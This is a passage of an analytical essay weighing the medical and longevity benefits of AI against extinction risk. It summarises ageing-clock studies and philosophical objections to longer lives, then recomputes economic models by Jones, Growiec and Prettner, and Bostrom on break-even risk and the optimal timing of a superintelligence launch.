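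The best candidates are ageing clocks, computer models that estimate a person's biological age from, for example, the proteins in their blood. In *AI-Designed Drug Makes Patients' Blood Look Biologically Younger, Study Shows*, Öz (2026) reports that researchers from Insilico, Harvard and elsewhere applied six clocks to blood from the rentosertib trial, measuring nearly 3,000 proteins in 42 patients with an average age of 67. All six clocks gave younger readings for patients who took the drug, while readings changed little in the placebo group. After four weeks on the highest daily dose, readings from the clocks that estimate chronological age had fallen by 2.7 to 3.5 years.

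Six clocks agreed, so the result is less likely to come from a quirk in any one of them. But the drug may only have improved the patients' lungs, which could by itself make their blood look younger. The readings also stopped improving after week four, and a 12-week study can't show whether anyone will live longer. To find out, researchers would have to give the drug to people without lung disease and follow them for years.

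AI has also produced findings about how cells age. In August 2025 OpenAI and Retro Biosciences, a longevity company, described a specialised model that redesigned two of the proteins scientists use to turn adult cells back into stem cells. In the laboratory, cells given the new proteins showed markers of this change at more than 50 times the level of cells given the natural ones. Some researchers hope to rejuvenate tissue by reprogramming its cells partway, and the new proteins could make that more efficient. But cells that go too far back can form tumours, and nobody yet knows whether partial reprogramming would be safe throughout a living person.

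### Which gains need superintelligence

People can already get some of these benefits from AI that is far from superintelligent. Insilico chose its lung drug in early 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and zasocitinib is about as old. Better drugs for known targets, better predictions of which candidates will fail, and ageing clocks all come from specialised systems or ones that companies sell today. Regulators could speed up trials without any new AI. Together, these tools and faster trials might cure or control many single diseases, which would prevent much suffering even though each cure adds only a few years to the average life. Whether governments could pursue specialised AI while holding back the more dangerous kind depends on policy as well as science.

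Amodei's compressed century depends on more general AI that can invent new methods and run whole research programmes. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that current systems can do this. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote when asked to do open-ended AI research. Biology has many open-ended problems, and it may take months of laboratory work to expose a wrong answer.

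Nobody knows how much intelligence it would take to slow or reverse ageing. Specialised AI might find the right drug targets within a couple of decades if a few of them control much of the process. But if ageing consists of many interacting kinds of damage, people may need a far more capable system or much more time. Bostrom's completion conjecture suggests that people would eventually develop treatments in either case, provided research continues and such treatments are possible. The main medical benefit of superintelligence would then be earlier treatments, which could determine whether people who are now middle-aged live to receive them. Even a superintelligence that designed a treatment in a week would have to wait for the results of a three-year trial, unless it could persuade doctors to trust a quicker test.

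## Whether much longer lives would be good, and what they are worth

Getting treatments for ageing sooner is a benefit only if people are better off living much longer, and many people doubt that they would be. When the Pew Research Center (2025) asked 8,750 American adults how long they wanted to live, the average answer was 91, about twelve years above US life expectancy. About 29% hoped to reach 100, but Good Faith Media's *Pew Study Examines Thoughts About Aging* (2025) reports that only 7% wanted to live past 120. The typical answer has hardly changed since 2013, when the Pew Research Center found a median of 90.

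Fear of frailty explains only part of this. In a poll by AARP, an organisation for older Americans, 89% of people aged 65 and over said they would like to reach 100 if they were sure of a sound mind and body. But when the longevity advocacy group A4LI (2025) asked people how long they would want to live if they and their loved ones stayed healthy, only 17% chose more than 100 years. In the same poll, 76% thought human lifespans should keep rising if medicine allows it. People may be basing their answers on the lives they know, since nobody has met a healthy 130-year-old. Someone who wants to live only to 91 can refuse treatment, so that preference is no reason to withhold it from people who want to live longer.

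### Whether a very long life would become tedious

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in "The Makropulos Case" (1973) that an endless life would be bad for the person living it. His example is Elena Makropulos, an opera character who takes an elixir and lives for 300 years at a biological age of 42. She is healthy but bored, because everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character has already happened to her, and she refuses another dose.

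Mitchell-Yellin explains Williams's reasoning in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*. People have *conditional* desires, such as wanting dinner, only on the assumption that they will be alive. *Categorical* desires, such as wanting to finish a book or fight for justice, give them a reason to stay alive. Williams argues that people have reason to want a future life only if they will still be the same person in it and if it offers some hope for their present categorical desires. He thinks an endless life must eventually fail one of these conditions. Either the old desires stop motivating the person, or new ones replace them and the one enjoying the life is no longer the same person.

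The second half of this dilemma looks weak. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) points out that toddlers have good reason to grow up, even though as adults they will pursue things no toddler would consider. The philosopher John Martin Fischer replies to the first half that people lose interest in some activities once they reach the goal, but other activities have no such goal and can stay compelling indefinitely. Listening to music is a plausible example. Against Professional Philosophy (2020) adds a condition from Fischer's earlier work, that people must space out repeatable pleasures.

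Gorman's *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited* builds a stronger version of the argument. If there are only finitely many projects worth pursuing, and each takes a finite time, an endless life will outlast them all. Even so, Gorman concludes only that many people would become intolerably bored. A few might have the right psychology to enjoy living forever, though nobody has good reason to expect to be one of them. Mitchell-Yellin worries more that the world might stop offering the things a person values.

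Neither version is a strong argument against medicine. An endless life would outlast any finite list of projects, but a life of 150 years might not. Even if people never aged and lived 1,400 years on average, fewer than one in a thousand would reach 10,000. They could also stop taking the treatment, as Makropulos did. If everyone did tire of life at 300, the benefit would be limited, but they could still gain more than two centuries over the present span.

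### A fair innings and a full cup

Another objection is that people who reach old age have already had their share of life. The health economist Alan Williams (1997), in *Intergenerational Equity*, describes the "fair innings" view, on which everyone is entitled to a normal span of healthy life, perhaps 70 years, and anyone who gets more is "living on borrowed time". The view concerns a person's whole life rather than their current condition, and it implies that a health service should favour the young more than efficiency alone would require. For instance, *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* describes the intuition that five more years for a 40-year-old matter more than six for a 70-year-old.

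Davies (2023), in *Healthcare Priorities*, objects that old people's lives have varied too widely, partly because of injustice, for all old people to deserve low priority. Members of the public who discussed the principle for *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?* also firmly rejected it as arbitrary and unfair. But even if the principle is right, it only determines who should be treated first when there isn't enough treatment for everyone. It doesn't imply that extra years are worthless to the old, just as giving money to the poor first doesn't imply that money is worthless to the rich.

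Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, distinguishes the fair innings view from a bolder one, which he calls the "full cup" view. On the full cup view, it is bad to die before about 70, but living well beyond 70 makes a person little better off because their life is already full. If living to 500 became normal, the age that counts as a fair innings would presumably rise to 500, but the age at which the cup is full would stay at about 70. If the full cup view is right, longer lives are worth much less, although people could still gain from better ones.

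Bostrom rejects it because he thinks people confuse age with what usually comes with it, such as pain, loneliness and the loss of friends and abilities. If a treatment restored youthful health, and friends and family lived on too, it is hard to see why a year should lose its value just because 70 others came before it. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people they had chosen to make decisions for them expected them to give up more. This is good evidence that old people value their lives more than others suppose. It doesn't show that the hundredth year is worth as much as the thirtieth, and elsewhere in the paper Bostrom himself allows for each extra year to be worth less than the last.

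### The Dragon-Tyrant

Bostrom made the positive case two decades earlier in a story, *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (Bostrom, 2005). A dragon demands ten thousand people a day, and later a hundred thousand, and the victims are always elders. The king builds a railway to deliver them, while learned people explain that the dragon is natural, gives life meaning and keeps the population down. Scientists eventually design a missile that can kill the dragon, and the king funds the project, which succeeds after twelve years. His first thought is that they could have saved millions by starting years earlier. The dragon stands for ageing, and Bostrom argues that people have the same compelling reasons to get rid of it.

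The fable is an effective test of whether an objection to longer lives is more than habit. People who lived without a dragon would not import one to prevent boredom or crowding. But the story also makes the case easier than it is. The dragon's victims are as vigorous as the young, its death frees everyone at once, and a missile that misses only causes a delay. A superintelligence that goes wrong could kill everyone.

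Even in the fable, the king chooses further checks over the earliest possible launch. A week before the planned date, the chief scientist tells him the missile is ready. Launching at once would save 700,000 people, but a miss would set the project back about four years, during which roughly 146 million people would die. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if another week of checks lowers the chance of a miss by at least half a percentage point.

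### Crowding, access and old rulers

Bostrom says the fable supports adding years of health, and that adding years of sickness at the end of life "would be pointless". Some objections to longevity are objections to frailty, such as the worry that young people would have to support ever more invalids. Much of the appeal of the full cup view also depends on frailty. Williams's objection still applies if people stay healthy, since Makropulos was healthy. Three objections about society also apply in that case.

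Crowding is the easiest objection to quantify. About 170,000 people die every day, so if nobody died, the world's population would grow by an extra 62 million people a year, or about 0.75%. Over centuries, birth rates matter more. If couples have 1.5 children on average, as in many rich countries, each generation is three quarters the size of the one before. A billion newborns and all their descendants would then never number more than four billion, even if they all lived forever. The total would be higher if people who stayed young for longer chose to have more children. Bostrom suggests that people could have children later and less often, use resources more efficiently or eventually settle space.

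Unequal access worries more people. In Pew's 2013 survey, 79% thought everyone should be able to get life-extending treatment, but two thirds expected that only the wealthy would, according to Nature World News (2013). Unequal access is a good reason to pay for other people's treatment, but a weaker reason to deny treatment to everyone. Poor countries can't afford enough heart surgery, and we don't ban it on those grounds.

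Neither of these replies deals with entrenched power, which good health makes worse. Suppose a dictator has a 1% chance of being overthrown each year and a 3% chance of dying. He will rule for another 25 years on average. If he stops ageing and his yearly risk of death falls to 0.07%, the average rises to 93 years. Term limits, compulsory retirement and inheritance taxes could partly replace death as a limit on power, but dictators tend to abolish term limits. When the king's advisers warn that killing the dragon would upset the social order, Bostrom answers that social orders exist for people's benefit, and that saving people's lives is generally good for them. That answers their complaint about lost jobs, but not the objection that a tyrant's survival is bad for everyone else. Entrenched power seems to be the strongest social objection, though it supports constraining rulers more than letting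 everybody age.

### How economists put a price on life

To compare longer lives with other goods, economists look at what people pay for small reductions in their risk of death, such as by buying a safer car or turning down higher pay for a dangerous job. Suppose 10,000 people each pay $1,150 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they pay $11.5 million and prevent one death on average, so the *value of a statistical life* is $11.5 million. The name is misleading because the figure is a price for small risks spread over many people, not what anyone would accept in exchange for their own life.

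A 40-year-old American can expect about 39.5 more years, so spreading the $11.5 million evenly over them values each year at roughly $290,000. If people care less about distant years, so that each counts 2% less than the one before, the same total implies a value of about $420,000 for a year of life now.

This method can give badly wrong results for large risks. Suppose someone has $2 million in lifetime wealth, gains the same wellbeing each time that wealth doubles, and would pay $1,150 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk.

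| Risk of death | Scaling up from the small risk | Most they would pay to remove it | Least they would accept to take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,150 | $1,150 | $1,150 |
| 1% | $115,000 | $112,000 | $120,000 |
| 10% | $1.15 million | $0.87 million | $1.79 million |
| 50% | $5.75 million | $1.89 million | $626 million |

Scaling up works well for a risk of 1% but fails at 50%. People can't pay more than they have, and extra money is worth less the richer someone is. If money eventually stopped adding anything to a person's life, no sum could persuade them to take some large risks. The same problem arises when the prize is extra years of life. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, even with $10,000 added to the prize.

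### What slower ageing is worth

*The economic value of targeting aging* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021) applies this method to the United States, starting from the $11.5 million figure. The model follows a person who decides how much to work, spend and rest over a lifetime, given their wages, expected health and chance of surviving to each age. A year of life is worth the dollar value of the enjoyment the person gets from that year's spending and leisure, plus whatever they save. A treatment is worth however much it adds to the total value of the person's remaining years.

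Different cases of longer life are named after fictional characters. Struldbruggs, from *Gulliver's Travels*, never die but keep decaying. Dorian Gray stays healthy until he dies, and Peter Pan doesn't grow old.

| Case | What changes | Value of the first extra year to a 40-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Struldbrugg | Longer life, with health declining as fast as now | $199,400 |
| Dorian Gray | Better health, with no change in length of life | $429,700 |
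| Peter Pan | Slower ageing, so both improve | $333,900 |

The Dorian Gray figure is for an extra year of *healthy* life expectancy, and the other two are for an extra year of life expectancy, healthy or not. An extra healthy year is worth about twice as much as an extra year of life in declining health. The value of slower ageing also falls less as lives get longer. By the thirtieth added year, the Struldbrugg gain is worth $74,300, or 37% of its starting value, while the Peter Pan gain is worth $189,600, or 57%.

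Scott and colleagues estimate that slowing ageing enough to raise US life expectancy by one year would be worth about $38 trillion in total, with $30 trillion going to people already alive and $8 trillion to people not yet born. That total is nearly twice what the American economy produced in 2019. A ten-year increase would be worth $367 trillion. These figures measure how much people value longer lives, not expected economic growth. The $38 trillion total depends heavily on how the gains are added up. Multiplying the individual values by the population would give nearly $100 trillion. The difference may be partly because a slowdown that adds a year at birth adds less for people who are already old.

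Scott and colleagues value slower ageing above curing any single disease because old people tend to have several diseases at once, so a cancer cure is worth more if the risk of heart failure falls too. Their example is metformin, a diabetes drug that may protect against several diseases of old age. In their model, its total value is well above the summed value of its effects on each disease, and often matches or exceeds the value of eradicating cancer, dementia or heart disease. The drug's assumed effects come from a study of 41,204 diabetic men and look implausibly large, with cancer falling by about two thirds. Scott and colleagues say the drug still needs a large trial. Even if metformin fails, their general argument would apply to anything that really slowed ageing.

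Other estimates are also large but vary a lot. An earlier model valued a gain of 2.2 years at $7.1 trillion, about a tenth of what Scott and colleagues get for two years. They attribute the difference mainly to that model's lower value of life, different discount rate, exclusion of people under 51 and slower introduction of the treatment. A review, *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs*, puts the gap at 270-fold, apparently because it compares one model's yearly average with the other's total. *International gains to achieving healthy longevity*, a newer study of several countries by Scott, Ashwin and colleagues, estimates that an extra year of life expectancy is worth 4–5% of GDP annually. The 2021 figure for the United States is about 3.5% on the same basis.

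All these estimates are for gains of a few years. Because each added year is worth less than the last, multiplying $38 trillion by a thousand would greatly overstate the value of living a thousand years longer.

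## How much extinction risk growth and longer lives could justify

Once longer lives have a value, we can ask what risk of extinction they would justify. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, gives the best-known answer in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which a journal published as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). He uses two small models of an economy transformed by AI. In both, an imaginary planner adds up everyone's wellbeing and picks whatever makes the expected total largest. Death counts as zero wellbeing, so the loss from extinction is the value of the years people would otherwise have lived.

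### Running a dangerous AI for a limited time

In the simpler model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, about five times the long-run American rate, but each year it runs has a chance δ of killing everyone. The planner chooses how many years to run it. To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once and that, if humanity survives, consumption then stays constant forever.

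Jones measures the loss in years of consumption. He values a life at $10 million, or $250,000 for each of a typical 40-year-old's remaining years. Consumption per person in the United States is around $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. If δ is 1%, another year of AI costs 0.01 × 6 = 0.06 of a year's consumption in expectation and adds 0.10, so the planner keeps going. But as people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from extra money. The planner therefore stops when

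value of a year of life = *g* / δ,

where *g* is the growth rate. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, this happens when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1 (*logarithmic utility*), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing approaches a fixed upper limit.

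| γ | Years of running AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity for a two-in-three chance of making everyone 55 times richer. But if δ is 2%, growth divided by risk is only 5, and a year of life is already worth 6, so the planner stops at once, whatever γ is. The same happens at any risk above 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7% a year. Jones calls his two values for the risk "completely made up", and experts disagree about the real risk by far more than one percentage point, so nobody could use this model to choose between forty years of AI and none.

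People with different incomes would also choose differently. If γ is 2, someone with half the average American consumption values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, while someone with twice the average would accept only about 0.8%. Jones concludes that poor people have more reason to gamble than rich ones. He worries in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* that the entrepreneurs designing AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. They are very rich, so on the model's assumptions they should be unusually cautious, unless their γ is low or they expect a disproportionate share of the gains.

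### A single gamble

Jones's other model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk when people adopt AI. Everyone dies immediately with probability δ. Otherwise, growth rises permanently from 2% to 10% a year, and the death rate *m* may fall from 1% to 0.5%. With today's population and consumption both set to 1, and γ above 1, total wellbeing is

*U*(*g*, *m*) = *ū* / (*r* + *m*) − 1 / [(γ − 1)(*r* + *m* + (γ − 1)*g*)].

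Here *ū* is the ceiling on the wellbeing one person can have in a year, and *r* is the discount rate minus the birth rate, which Jones sets at 1%. The planner adopts AI if (1 − δ) times wellbeing with AI exceeds wellbeing without it. The *break-even risk*, at which the two options are equally good, is therefore

δ* = 1 − *U*(without AI) / *U*(with AI).

If γ is 2 and a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the ceiling is 7. Wellbeing without AI is then 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325. Faster growth with the same death rate raises it to 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7. The break-even risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

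| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, infinite consumption is worth little more than 10% growth. With γ at 2, an average American already gets 6 of a possible 7 units of wellbeing a year, so no amount of wealth could make a year more than a sixth better. When γ is 1, wellbeing has no upper limit, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption. Jones finds this result unappealing and prefers higher values of γ.

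Longer life has a much larger effect because it adds years instead of improving existing ones. Jones writes that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". At a death rate of 1% and *r* of 1%, the planner counts 1/0.02 = 50 discounted years per person. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67. For that gain, a planner who cared only about years would accept any extinction risk below 1 − 50/66.7, or 25%. Faster growth adds the other four percentage points.

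### Halving death rates does not double life expectancy

Jones assumes that people face the same annual chance of death at every age, so halving it from 1% to 0.5% doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. In reality the risk rises with age, so halving it would add far fewer years.

Vaupel (1985), in *How Change in Age-Specific Mortality Affects Life Expectancy*, measured how much this matters using Swedish data for 1982. Cutting death rates by 1% at every age would have lengthened men's lives by about 0.15% and women's by about 0.13%. If death rates had been the same at all ages, as Jones assumes, the gain would have been 1%. Vaupel also interprets these figures by supposing that everyone could escape death once. With a constant death rate, each person saved could expect another full lifetime, because a 90-year-old would be as likely to survive the next year as a 20-year-old. In Sweden,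 escaping death once would have lengthened the average man's life by only about 15%.

Because death rates rise with age as Gompertz described, halving them adds only about eight years of life. Vaupel's projections imply a similar gain of about six to nine years, depending on how steeply death rates rise with age. Eight years is 10% of an 80-year life. In Jones's model, a life 10% longer means a life expectancy of 110 years and a death rate of 1/110, or 0.909%. Jones doesn't report this case, but putting that death rate into his formula, with γ at 2 and 10% growth, gives a new result:

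*U*(with AI) = 7/0.01909 − 1/0.11909 = 358.3

δ* = 1 − 325/358.3 = 9.3%.

The break-even risk is therefore about 9% rather than 29%, and faster growth alone accounts for about half of that 9%. The estimate is rough because it still uses a single death rate for everyone, although most deaths occur in old age. But it shows that Jones's most striking result depends on doubling the length of life, which halving death rates would not do.

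An AI that did double life expectancy could still justify an extinction risk of about 29% on Jones's other assumptions, but it would have to slow or reverse ageing, not just cure diseases. The table gives the break-even risk at different life expectancies, with γ at 2 and 10% growth. The figures for 100 and 200 years are Jones's, and the others are new calculations from his formula.

| Life expectancy if AI goes well | Break-even risk |
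|---|---|
| 100 years | 4.9% |
| 110 years | 9.3% |
| 150 years | 21% |
| 200 years | 29% |
| 1,000 years | 48% |

Jones also assumes that death rates fall as soon as people adopt AI. If growth sped up immediately but death rates halved only after 20 years, his formula would give a break-even risk of about 23% instead of 29%. The delay affects the result less than the length of life does, at least for a planner who also counts people born after the treatments arrive.

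### Giving the future more weight

People who care more about the distant future usually accept less extinction risk. Jones gets this result when AI only makes people richer. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, lowering *r* from 1% to −0.45%, so that later generations count for more, cuts the break-even risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. The planner has more future to lose, and the ceiling on wellbeing limits how much wealth can improve that future.

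But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change *raises* the break-even risk, from 30% to 91%. For each person alive today, the planner now counts 1/0.0055, or about 180, discounted years without AI, and 1/0.0005, or 2,000, with AI if humanity survives. Because the second total is about eleven times the first, the planner breaks even with only a 9% chance of survival.

These 2,000 years include years lived by people not yet born. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and the total includes all the extra people. He anticipates this objection with an example in which the same number of people are born each year and the planner doesn't discount at all. Doubling everyone's lifespan would then double the number of people alive at any time, and the planner would accept a risk of up to 50%. So low discounting can justify large risks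 even without permanent population growth, though not risks as high as 91%.

Both results depend heavily on the assumption that lifespans double. If lifespans increase by only 10%, the break-even risk falls from 91% to about 19% in the first case and from 50% to about 9% in the second. These are also new calculations using Jones's assumptions.

### A stricter limit, and why it is so strict

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, revised April 2026), Growiec and Prettner find a much lower tolerance for risk. They assume that AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year but doesn't lengthen lives, and that the planner discounts the future by 3% a year. With γ at 1.5, which they consider realistic, the planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. With logarithmic utility, the limit is about 45%.

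The 0.28% figure seems too low because of how Growiec and Prettner measure wellbeing. Jones chooses the ceiling so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, in line with how people trade money against small risks of death. Growiec and Prettner instead set wellbeing to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, which they put extremely low. Their results imply that a year of life is worth about 430 years of today's consumption when γ is 1.5, many times higher than standard estimates. If a year of life is instead worth six years of consumption and nothing else changes, the break-even risk is about 16%. Their very low limit therefore comes mostly from the value they place on life, not from γ alone.

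Their estimates of what people should pay to avoid extinction hold up better. Even with logarithmic utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, the figure is still about 80%. The same planner would take a 45% risk if there were no other way to get the benefits. Because a planner can accept that gamble and still be willing to give up most of its consumption to make it safer, a high break-even risk is no argument against spending on safety.

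### Spending money to reduce the risk

Jones acknowledges that *The A.I. Dilemma* leaves out safety work, and that waiting may be better if it lets people reduce the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), he assumes that developers will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's economic output per person.

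How much people should spend also depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's main case, there is a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years. Safety work could eliminate at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's output on it would eliminate half of what can be eliminated. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For comparison, he estimates that Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

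Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk, the value of life and how well spending reduces the risk. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output a year, even though he gave no weight to future generations. In a third of the simulations it was zero, mostly because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. Nobody has measured how much a dollar of safety research reduces extinction risk, so these percentages are less reliable than the argument that a high value of life justifies spending a lot if the spending works.

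### Whether extinction is worse than many separate deaths

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 10% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person faces a 10% chance of dying in both cases. Jones notes that many people think extinction is worse, and that treating it as worse could lower the break-even risks.

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) gives a reason for treating extinction differently from individual death. The two are the same to someone who cares only about their own life. But someone who also cares about their descendants can partly make up for the risk of their own death by having children, and extinction would kill the children too. Suppose that 1% of people die each year, births exactly replace them, and there is a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction. The selfish person discounts the future by about 1.1% a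 year, but a family line that values every generation equally discounts it by only 0.1%. Extinction is almost the only risk to the family line because births offset individual deaths.

Growiec and Prettner conclude from this that acknowledging a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient and gives them less reason to invest in preventing it, because they are less likely to be around to enjoy the results. In Jones's spending model, by contrast, doubling the initial risk from 1% to 2% raises the best level of safety spending from 15.8% to 23.2% of output. A higher risk makes most long-term investments less attractive, but it also means safety spending can remove more danger. If the spending works and takes effect before the danger arrives, the second effect can easily be larger.

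### Changes to population and ordinary growth

Jones lets AI change the death rate but not the birth rate. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) considers an AI that raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, and finds that the break-even risk rises to 52%, compared with 30% in the original model. If extra people count for less as the population grows, the break-even risk is 36% or 8%, depending on how fast their value declines. The 36% figure is hard to defend because harsimony measures population in a way that gives a world whose population stays at today's level the same value as extinction. But the wide range shows how much the answer depends on the value of adding people.

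In Jones's simpler model, the economy stops growing when the planner turns AI off, which makes turning it off look worse than it would be. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year and spreads the extinction risk over time. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10% growth under AI and a 1% yearly risk, this shortens how long the planner should run AI from 37 years to 15 and lowers the total risk the planner accepts from about 31% to 14%. If AI brings 30% growth, ordinary growth makes much less difference, because 2% is a poor substitute.

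## Choosing when to launch superintelligence

In most of these models, the risk of extinction stays the same however long people wait. If safety research lowers that risk over time, delaying the launch of superintelligence becomes a third option besides launching now and never launching. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks how long it would be worth waiting. He takes a *person-affecting view*, which counts only effects on people who exist regardless of the choice, and leaves future generations to later work.

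Bostrom compares people today with a patient who has severe heart disease and is considering bypass surgery. Each day without the operation brings a small risk of a fatal heart attack, and these risks add up. The operation might kill the patient at once, but success would bring many more years in better health. The patient could also wait for a more skilful surgeon and hope to survive until then. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which some critics use, because a healthy person can go on living by refusing to play, but nobody can avoid ageing by refusing to build superintelligence. The surgery comparison suits individuals better than humanity, which has no fatal illness and could outlive everyone now alive.

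### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching at once and never launching. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If launching kills everyone with probability *p*, it raises the average when

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40, or *p* < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%.

The 40 years are roughly the gap between world life expectancy at birth, about 73, and the median age of people alive today, a little over 30. The 1,400 years come from the death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries, who have a 0.05–0.08% chance of dying in a given year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. If medicine could hold everyone's risk at 0.07%, the average life would last 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. Bostrom considers this estimate cautious because superintelligence might prevent many of the remaining deaths too.

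The break-even risk is much lower if superintelligence does less to slow ageing. It is 33% in Bostrom's example where average remaining life rises only from 40 years to 60. It rises to 67% if the years after launch are also twice as good, and to 93% if they are ten times as good. Halving death rates at every age, which adds about eight years, would justify a risk of only 1 − 40/48, or 17%. So the 97% figure depends on nearly ending ageing, much as Jones's highest figures depend on doubling the length of life.

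### How long to wait

A 97% threshold means only that launching beats *never* launching. Waiting may be far better than either. In Bostrom's timing model, people die at a yearly rate *m*₀ before launch and *m*₁ after a successful one. The risk that a launch kills everyone starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r*. If safety work removes 20% of the remaining risk each year, *r* = −ln(1 − 0.20) = 0.223. Someone alive today can then expect to live

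*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

more years if the launch happens after *t* years. The first term counts the years before launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the length of life that follows. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to launch:

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

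If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now.

If the risk is 50% today and falls by 20% a year, with *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400, the best wait is (1/0.223) × ln(0.5 × 0.248/0.0243), or 7.3 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 9.8%. This example and its variations below are new calculations from Bostrom's formulas, not results he reports.

| Years waited | Risk at launch | Chance of living until launch | Expected years of life |
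|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 700 |
| 2 | 32% | 95% | 908 |
| 5 | 16% | 88% | 1,038 |
| 7.3 | 9.8% | 83% | 1,059 |
| 10 | 5.4% | 78% | 1,041 |
| 20 | 0.6% | 61% | 860 |

Launching two or three years early or late makes little difference, which matters to anyone who has other reasons to wait. A reader who programmed Bostrom's model found that if the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is eight months. Someone willing to give up a tenth of their expected years for the sake of future generations would wait 11 years instead, which would cut the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%.

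The risk at launch does not depend on the risk today. Substituting *t*\* into *p*₀e^(−*rt*) makes *p*₀ cancel, leaving

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

In the example, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 9.8%, whether it starts at 20%, 50% or 80%. The wait is 3.2, 7.3 or 9.4 years respectively. The starting risk doesn't change the launch point because the decision to wait a little longer depends on what the extra time would achieve from then on. At a risk of 9.8%, more waiting lowers the risk by 2.18 percentage points a year. It also exposes people to a 2.5% yearly chance of dying before launch, but they lose a long life that way only if the launch would have worked. The yearly loss is therefore 2.25 points, or 2.18 after subtracting the value of the time they live while waiting. This equals the gain, so it is time to launch.

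The speed of safety progress matters a great deal. Bostrom's own waiting times follow, with the risk at launch added from the formula above.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk is 20% now | Wait if 50% | Wait if 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
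| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years where the table has 31.4, which the same reader identified as a typing error.) The longest waits come at intermediate rates of progress, because a short wait is enough when progress is fast and waiting is hardly worthwhile when it is very slow. With no progress at all, the model's only choice is between launching now and never launching, and launching now comes out better even at a 95% risk of killing everyone.

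The best time to launch also depends on the death rate before launch. If ordinary medicine halved that rate, so that people had 80 years left on average, waiting would be less dangerous. The best wait in the main example would rise from 7.3 years to 10.3, and the risk at launch would fall from 9.8% to 5%.

Bostrom's death rate seems too high for this purpose. At 2.5% a year, 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die in the first year, but only about 62 million people, or 0.8%, die each year. The constant rate gives the right average length of life but puts too many deaths early, because most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. Correcting the rate to 0.8%, while keeping the same ethical assumptions, changes the result substantially. The formula then gives a wait of roughly 12 years and a risk at launch of about 3%.

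### Discounting, better lives and diminishing value

Bostrom then drops the assumption that every year of life counts equally. The next table adds his refinements to the main example one at a time.

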